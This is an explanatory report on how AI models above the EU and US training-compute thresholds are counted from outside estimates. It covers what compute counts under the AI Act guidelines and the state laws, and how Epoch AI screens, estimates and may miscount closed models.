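# Counting closed AI models above regulatory compute thresholds from outside estimates

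## The thresholds, and why outsiders do the counting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used training compute thresholds to pick out the models they want to watch most closely, and have placed duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a series of American rules. Most developers of closed models (models whose weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, stay private) do not publish their training compute. Public knowledge of which models exceed the thresholds therefore comes largely from outside estimates, above all those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models.

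### How much computation 10^25 operations is

The thresholds are set in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the unit chip makers use to rate processors, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse, so in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends using "FLOP" only for the quantity. He also advised the EU to write just "operations", because developers might one day train mostly with whole-number (integer) arithmetic. The American texts cover "integer or floating-point operations", but the EU text still covers only floating-point operations.

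Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number formats usually used for training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. Heim assumes a rent of $1.80 per chip-hour, which he calls optimistic. At that rate, the run would cost about $12 million, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much. His price excludes staff and all development work beyond the final training run.

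Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), the report that launched Epoch AI's count of large models, puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, at December 2023 cloud prices. Since cost rises roughly in proportion to compute, that implies tens of millions of dollars for 10^25 and hundreds of millions for 10^26. An analysis of a 2025 California bill also puts training spending by companies at the 10^26 level at "hundreds of millions of dollars". These estimates are accurate only to within a factor of several, but that is enough to show what kind of company the thresholds reach.

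Known models also give a sense of the thresholds' scale. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at roughly 10^23 FLOP. The open-weight model Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24, which Rahman and colleagues estimated to be about a fifth of the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. That would put GPT-4 near 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, so even this number is an outside estimate.

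### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The main reason for basing thresholds on compute is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and how well it performs. Heim argues that more capable models bring more risk, through misuse or unexpected behaviour, though he concedes that this link between capability and risk is the most controversial part of the case.

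Almost as important, a developer can calculate training compute from the planned architecture and the amount of training data before the run begins, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires a model. Companies have to do this calculation anyway to budget for a frontier run, which ties up tens of thousands of chips. Lawmakers have used this to write rules that apply before a model is finished. A European provider's duty to notify the Commission begins as soon as it knows that its model will cross the threshold. The 2023 American executive order covered planned training as well as training under way, and California's definition includes companies that have only started a qualifying run.

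Heim adds practical advantages. Compute is a single number and easy to calculate. It is also hard to game, because a developer can tune a model to a particular test without changing its general ability much, but using less compute will, other things equal, produce a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included an explicit cost condition. It would have covered models above 10^26 operations only where the computation cost more than $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

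Critics question the "other things equal" assumption. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold may eventually miss capable models. It may also catch ordinary ones as more companies become able to afford a training run of that size, and Rahman and colleagues suggested that thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the leading edge. Heim replies that a threshold should only trigger a closer look at a model and should not alone determine how the model is regulated. That defense would be weaker for a rule that imposed heavy duties automatically. The EU's rule falls in between, since the duties follow from the presumption unless the provider can rebut it.

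Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Heim thinks hardware efficiency is a misplaced reason, because better hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper but does not change what a model gains from them.

### The rules and their status

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model falls into the class "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider notifies the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission may also place other models in the class on its own initiative. A list of models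 above 10^25 FLOP is therefore close to, but not identical to, a list of systemic-risk models.

Providers of these models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10^25 threshold in May 2026 as "currently under review". The same page gives a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

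The US threshold began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a rule that would have required developers to file notifications every quarter, according to a summary in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). An order printed in the Federal Register (2025) eleven days later directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order.

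State law kept the 10^26 threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of the first such act, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes how the act was signed and amended.

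The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same in its engrossed version, which predates the final text. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the finished act, it is the first in the country to make large developers hire outside auditors. The audits start in 2028, according to another firm's account, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

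The table gives each rule with its status on 7 October 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must report what | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Cumulative compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
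| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Companies notify the federal government of current and planned training and share safety-test results | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Heim; CounselStack |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | More than 10^26 operations in a training run | Companies report each quarter on training runs and large computing clusters | Proposed 11 September 2024; not final in a copy of 15 November 2024; the order behind it is revoked | AGORA |
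| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | Frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large ones also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risk assessments | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, with 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Legislature; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
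| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York; large developers also hire an independent auditor every year | Enacted by July 2026; disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |

### Why the figure stays private

Heim notes that researchers once commonly reported a new model's compute as a number of operations, but now do so less often, probably because companies see a competitive advantage in withholding it. By April 2024, the compute figures circulating for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were already estimates.

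The laws in the table do little to make compute figures public again. In the EU, the provider's notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission presumably receives compute figures. The Commission's AI Office receives the notification but does not publish it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it does not require the list to include the models' compute.

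The state laws require even less disclosure. A transparency report in California must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. New York's disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Neither state requires developers to say how much compute they used. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a statement. From 2027, a reader of that list could infer that a given company has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations. The list would not identify the model, and it would omit frontier developers with revenues below $500 million.

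California's legislators seem to have recognized this difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to consider how far people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Heim had listed external verifiability among the strengths of compute thresholds, but he was mostly thinking of checks by cloud providers, who can see how much computing their customers use without seeing the model itself. Such checks could help a regulator, but they give the public no data for counting models.

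### Who keeps the count

Epoch AI has done this counting most systematically. When Rahman and colleagues introduced its dataset of large-scale models in April 2024, they cited the executive order and the AI Act as their motive and committed to keeping the data up to date. The dataset covers models above 10^23 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American one, so models near either threshold fall well within its range. The first edition had 81 models, from the game-playing system AlphaGo to Google's Gemini. Where a developer had not reported its compute, the team estimated it.

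Rahman and colleagues also kept a separate table of 86 models that might exceed 10^23 FLOP but that they had too little information to classify. It included Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, which were among the most prominent systems of the day, so the early dataset was least complete for the closed models that regulators cared about most. The researchers ended by asking developers to report their compute.

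By October 2024 Epoch AI had more than 200 models above its compute floor and was explicitly comparing them with the regulatory thresholds. It judged that a few models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, had likely passed 10^25 FLOP, and it believed that none in its data had passed 10^26. Anyone can download the data, and Epoch AI aimed to add major models within two weeks of release.

Other organisations keep lists of models, but none found for this report rivals Epoch AI's as a source of compute figures. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models maintains a public graph and table of foundation models, the datasets behind them and the models derived from them. Epoch AI searched it for details to help estimate compute. Heim refers readers to Epoch AI's database for the data behind his chart of models against the legal thresholds. Much of the public discussion thus rests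 on one organisation's estimates, and an error in its method would spread widely before anyone had an independent figure to compare it with.

Anyone repeating or checking such a count must decide which compute to include, use public evidence to estimate how much each model used, and decide what to do when the answer is uncertain, as it usually is. Developers spend compute on fine-tuning, experiments and generating data as well as on the main training run, and the laws differ on which of these count. In October 2024, even Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allowed for an error of a factor of three in either direction. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP with that grade could have used anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold.

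## What the laws count and what the trackers count

The EU's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, a term the AI Act explains only briefly. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), it includes the computation a provider uses before release to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Pre-training is the long main run that gives a model general abilities from a large amount of data. Synthetic data is training material generated by AI models, and fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training on selected examples.

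Providers need more detail than this to work out a total, which they can find in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and may amend or withdraw them. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates them 18 July 2026, probably by mistake.

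### Which computation counts

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute used to generate training data therefore counts toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

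A provider that trains on private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for output it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the 10 without the rest. Providers that merge several models or start from existing weights must also add the compute used to train those weights.

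The annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted based on its scores. The general rule seems to cover it, because the adjustments are parameter updates and the model's attempts can naturally be read as private synthetic data.

The Commission also gives examples of compute that providers may leave out, and warns that the list may change:

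- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training a "parent" model for distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs;
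- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation could change a count considerably. A company can train a very large model, use it to train a much smaller one, and leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The smaller model may then fall below 10^25 FLOP even though its abilities depend on a training run far above that threshold.

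### How exact the provider's figure must be

Providers may estimate their compute by any method, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The architecture-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. In both cases providers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers often have to estimate compute before training is complete. They should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. A notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its actual and expected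 compute in case the total later reaches it.

With a 30 per cent margin, an honest estimate can fall on one side of the threshold when the true total is on the other. If a provider estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be just over 10^25, and if it estimates 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be just under. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a provider that arrives at 9 × 10^24 in good faith does not have to notify yet, although its model may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Of two careful companies with identical training runs, one could have to notify and the other not. The margin is still much narrower than the factor of three in either direction that Epoch AI allowed for its best estimates in 2024.

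### A proposal to include by default

Heim, whose case for compute thresholds came up earlier, also co-wrote a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) propose an "inclusionary-by-default" framework, in which compute should count unless a clear criterion exempts it. They reason that training methods change too quickly for any fixed list of techniques to last. The study presents their views, not the Commission's.

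Erben and colleagues count compute as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate the second criterion with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned entirely by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so nearly all the compute went into producing examples. These examples were useful mainly to the version of the network that had generated them, so they would count the search as training compute.

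By the same test, the "inclusionary" proposal would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, which a company could use to train any number of models. It compares such data to an ordinary dataset and adds that auditors would struggle to identify synthetic data or the model that produced it. It also aims to treat companies that generate their own data the same as those that buy it. However, it acknowledges that the recital names synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Excluding this compute gives a lower total than the Commission's guidelines do.

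The two approaches also differ over models built from other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only some of its parts for each input). They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. A provider following the Commission's annex would apparently add up all ten and report 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule would let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that this is common.

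They also propose that providers estimate compute with both the hardware method and the architecture method, then take the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product). Among 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A gap of that size puts the mean within a factor of about 1.18 of either figure. They round this up to 20 per cent and suggest that providers need not track in detail techniques that together use less than that share of total compute, unless the regulator asks.

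Whether such a cut-off makes a difference depends on the model. By one rough estimate, one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek put about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training, which covers everything after pre-training. Erben and colleagues defend their cut-off by arguing that thresholds sort models by order of magnitude, so an error of 20 per cent hardly matters. But an error of that size is enough to decide whether a model just below 10^25 crosses the threshold.

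### Later training in California

California's SB 53 also counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications toward its 10^26 total, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise calls the total cumulative. A model could therefore start below 10^26 and become a frontier model after enough further training.

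The EU recital mentions synthetic data but Orrick's list does not, so developers in California may be able to argue that generating it does not count. The phrase "material modifications" also leaves unclear how small a change a developer may ignore.

### What counts as one model

A compute total helps in counting models only if we know which releases it covers. Developers often release a model in several versions and update it for months, and a regulator could treat these as one model or as many.

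The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including all later development by the provider, before or after release. A chat version, a reasoning version and an update a year later therefore count as one model with one running total of compute. The recital mentions only work "prior to deployment", but the Commission asks providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, which suggests that training after release counts too.

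A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, and the outcome ultimately depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to these downstream companies, never to the original provider. If it is unclear who made a modification, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission would consider who controls the weights, among other things.

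The Commission chose a relative measure because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is close to a third of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27.

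If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a modified systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. When the original's compute is secret, a modifier can therefore become a provider after using much less compute. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met the one-third criterion, but it expected more to meet it as companies used more compute for modifications.

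Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, counts each new training run above the threshold as one model. Post-training does not add another, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Epoch AI chose this rule to avoid counting a potentially large number of variants that are hard to track. It acknowledged that some variants might be important in their own right, and that a law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

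Epoch AI's example of such a law was an EU one-third test that treated any sufficiently large modification as a "distinct" model. The final guidelines, published about seven weeks later, limited the test to modifications by outside companies. The EU and Epoch AI now count a developer's own releases in nearly the same way, since both treat a large training run and what the developer later builds on it as one unit.

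But an outsider can apply the rule only where it knows which releases share a base model. On its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI treated all variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, which was easy because Meta publishes the weights. The list had separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI believed o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but did not know which one. If OpenAI had built both on GPT-4o, all three would have counted as one model under the rule.

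### An invented example

Suppose a company pre-trains a language model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes it with another 0.1 × 10^24 and releases it as a chatbot. Three months later it uses 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and releases a reasoning version. For a third release, it uses 1.0 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data with the model, keeps the best tenth and uses 0.3 × 10^24 to train on it. The company never publishes the data. These proportions are realistic. The reinforcement learning is about 16 per cent of the second release's compute, somewhat below DeepSeek's share for R1.

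Under the Commission's guidelines, the company has one model, whose running total is 8.1 × 10^24 at the first release, 9.6 × 10^24 at the second and 1.09 × 10^25 at the third. The model crosses the threshold during its third round of training. If the company planned that round in advance, its duty to notify began with the plan. The final total is only 9 per cent over the threshold, well inside the permitted margin of error, so a slightly lower good-faith estimate would have left the company with no duty to notify.

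The table shows what happens to the same three releases under different rules.

| Rule | Total after the third release (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, synthetic data kept private | 1.09 × 10^25 | Yes | One |
| European Commission, synthetic data published | 9.9 × 10^24 | No | One |
| Erben and colleagues, reusable synthetic data excluded | 9.9 × 10^24 | No | Left open |
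| Each release as a separate model, with all earlier compute included | 8.1 × 10^24, 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.09 × 10^25 | Only the third | Three |
| Epoch AI's unit, with only pre-training visible | 8.0 × 10^24 | No | One |

Publishing the data takes the model below the European threshold without changing the model. Erben and colleagues' cut-off could lower the reported total further. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on the synthetic data make up about 19 per cent of their total of 9.9 × 10^24, so the company could certify that these items are small and report only the pre-training run in detail.

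If every figure were ten times larger, the original run and all later training would add up to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. Including the compute used to generate the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.09 × 10^26, which is above it. Whether this company is a frontier developer would therefore depend on whether that compute counts, and Orrick's summary does not mention it.

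Suppose another company obtains the weights of the first release, whose total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it further. If the company uses 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than one third of that total (2.7 × 10^24), it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the annex, providers include the compute behind any weights they start from, so the new model's total appears to be 1.11 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the company uses 2.5 × 10^24, the combined compute is still above 10^25, but the modification is below one third. The second company is then not a provider under the indicative criterion, and the first company's own total has not changed, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to notify the Commission. If the second company had no way of knowing or estimating the original's compute, 3.3 × 10^22 would be enough to make it a provider, about an eightieth of the one-third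 figure.

### Which way a tracker's count errs

Even with perfect estimates of pre-training compute, a tracker would tend to miss models that crossed a threshold through work done after pre-training. When it can, Epoch AI estimates compute from parameter count and dataset size, or from how much hardware was used and for how long. Developers who disclose these details usually describe the main run, and outsiders can seldom see how much output a company generated and discarded.

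If later work adds a quarter to the pre-training compute, as it roughly did for R1, the models at risk of being missed are those with pre-training runs between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This narrow range widens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. If later work used as much compute as pre-training, the range would begin at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Modifications by other companies can also add models to the legal count that a count of large training runs would omit. The legal count can include models that the public never sees, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market even if a company uses it only internally, provided that the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Epoch AI can include only publicly known models. Models may also enter the legal count earlier, because providers may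 have to notify the Commission before training is finished, whereas a tracker usually learns of a model at release or later.

Other differences make a tracker's count too high. If OpenAI did build o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, Epoch AI's mid-2025 total of 33 models included two too many. A tracker may also list models that nobody offers in the EU, or models whose providers have persuaded the Commission that they pose no systemic risk. Duplicate entries are most likely among well-known closed models far above the threshold, because developers release many versions of them and say little about how the versions are related. Close to the threshold, compute from later training and data generation can determine whether a model crosses it, so a tracker that counts only pre-training compute is more likely to list too few models than too many.

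## How trackers find models that might qualify

Epoch AI first uses quick checks to list models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, then estimates the training compute of each one. A model that this search misses gets no estimate, even if it is far above the threshold. Epoch AI published the search procedure alongside its mid-2025 list of 33 models.

### The three sources

Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading AI companies, at top-scoring models on benchmarks and leaderboards, and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights.

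It started with the companies, because few have the hardware for a training run of this size. It reviewed all the recent releases of seven developers known to have enough: Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It only briefly checked for large new releases from other organisations that already had a model in its database of notable models.

Anthropic is not among the seven companies, and Epoch AI does not explain why. The seven account for 20 of the 33 models on the final list, so a search limited to companies with well-known hardware would have found only about 60 per cent of them. Of the other 13, five are from Anthropic, two each from Zhipu AI, Inflection and Mistral, and one each from Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Microsoft got the full review but has no models on the list.

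The benchmarks and leaderboards were meant to catch models from lesser-known developers. The Hugging Face search covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so it adds nothing to a count of closed models. Epoch AI does not state the minimum downloads or model size it required. In their 2024 search for models above 10^23 FLOP, Rahman and colleagues looked at those with more than 100 downloads and at least a billion parameters.

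That earlier search also covered news in 15 languages besides English. For each language, the researchers read the first 100 results for several AI-related keywords. Chinese was among the most productive languages. Baidu searches for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the researchers had not known about. Scholarly searches found no large model that the other methods had missed. Since at least September 2025, Epoch AI has run an automated weekly Google search for new models, and staff add others by hand, according to its *Data on AI Models*.

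### The screening scores

Epoch AI compared language models with the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all announced in 2023, which it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. Any model that scored at least as high on a test as the lowest-scoring of the three became a candidate.

Epoch AI applied this rule to common tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It also checked the leaderboards HELM, run by Stanford University, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer. Taking the lowest score is reasonable for a first pass because a false candidate adds only the work of an estimate, while a missed model is left out of the count.

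Epoch AI set a lower bar for Chinese developers. It checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, CompassRank and CompassArena, for any model that scored above models known to be trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Meta's Llama-3 70B, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A bar just below the threshold lets in more candidates and makes the search less likely to miss a model slightly above the threshold.

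Epoch AI estimated the compute of each model that passed the screen before deciding whether to list it. It used training details if the developer had published enough of them, and otherwise relied mostly on test scores. For some closed models, it therefore used test scores both to pick the model as a candidate and to judge whether it was over the threshold, which makes the second step a less independent check than it seems.

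### Video, images and other kinds of model

Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks. Their developers often report no scores or use different tests, so Epoch AI went through the leading products one by one.

For video, Epoch AI compared models with Movie Gen, a Meta system whose reported training compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that a worse-performing video model released within a year of Movie Gen had probably used less compute, and left such models out. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests and on leaderboards, and both companies had enough hardware for a larger run. Epoch AI put both models on the list, along with Veo 3, but gave no compute figure for any of them. It judged the other leading video models to be below the threshold. Two of these, Kling and Seedance, performed well enough that it placed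 them among 22 models it believed were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

For images, Epoch AI used Stable Diffusion 3 as the comparison. Its reported compute is below 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI also noted that Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards in mid-2025, although its developer probably could not have afforded a 10^25 FLOP run. Epoch AI concluded that no image model belonged on the list.

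The Recraft example also weakens the case for the video models. If a company with modest resources can make one of the best-liked image generators, users' preferences are weak evidence of training compute, and a video model could likewise beat Movie Gen because of better data or methods. OpenAI and Google could afford a training run above the threshold, which is some evidence, but the same is true of almost anything they release, so the three video entries are among the weakest on the list.

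Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above the threshold and found none that had been publicly disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which documents how models enter the database, coverage is probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation. Finding no audio models is therefore weaker evidence that none exist above the threshold than the same result would be for language models.

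### Models the search cannot see

Epoch AI can list an announced model before its release. Its mid-2025 list included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training. The list can miss models that companies never announce. Rahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might keep large models secret, and said they did not know how many had done so.

In May 2025, Epoch AI thought that the largest models at any given time were probably public, while smaller ones might not be. This is less reassuring for counts above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than for counts above the American one, because the largest models now use far more compute than the European threshold. The mid-2025 estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was about 46 times that threshold.

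The biggest developers can also now complete a 10^25 FLOP training run with a small share of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. It also estimates that a company with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s, about 6 per cent of OpenAI's total, would reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly three days.

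Epoch AI also found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest may go to experiments too small to reach a regulatory threshold, but outsiders could not tell whether it also included a run above 10^25 FLOP. A model that a company uses only internally can still fall under the AI Act.

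Some developers sell AI products without putting their models on leaderboards. Rahman and colleagues mention the security companies Darktrace and McAfee, which disclose few technical details. Other products may not contain a new model. The researchers could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on an OpenAI model or its own. Counting every such product would inflate the total, but ignoring them all could miss models that belong in it.

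A company that stays off leaderboards, keeps its weights private and is not one of the seven does not appear in any of the three main sources, unless it already has a notable model or makes the news. Aramco's model shows that large runs happen outside the AI industry. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameter count and dataset size. Without those two numbers, Epoch AI might at best have placed the model among those it could not rule out.

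Other models appear in the database late. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. A provider's duty to notify the Commission can begin before release, so a regulator that waited for a tracker to find a model would usually learn of it later than the law intends, and sometimes much later.

Even a model that Epoch AI finds may never get a compute figure. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to its database's fields, reported that 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38 per cent, had a training compute figure in autumn 2026. Many of the models without a figure are small or old, so the gap doesn't show how many large models lack one.

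### A 2023 bar for newer models

Developers have learned to get better results from the same amount of compute, so models far below 10^25 FLOP now outperform the 2023 models that set the bar. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a language model's results on many benchmarks. The original screen used individual benchmarks and leaderboards, so the ECI only approximates what that screen would find today. The scores and compute figures are from August 2026, except the compute judgement for o4-mini, which is from mid-2025.

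| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 120.9 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | No figure; probably below 10^25 | 146.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
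| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 1/23 of GPT-4's compute and scores higher. The margins of error for those two scores overlap, but the entire range for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is above GPT-4's. Errors in the compute estimates can't explain the pattern either, because Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 both have Epoch AI's highest confidence grade and would still be under 10^25 FLOP if their true figures were three times as high.

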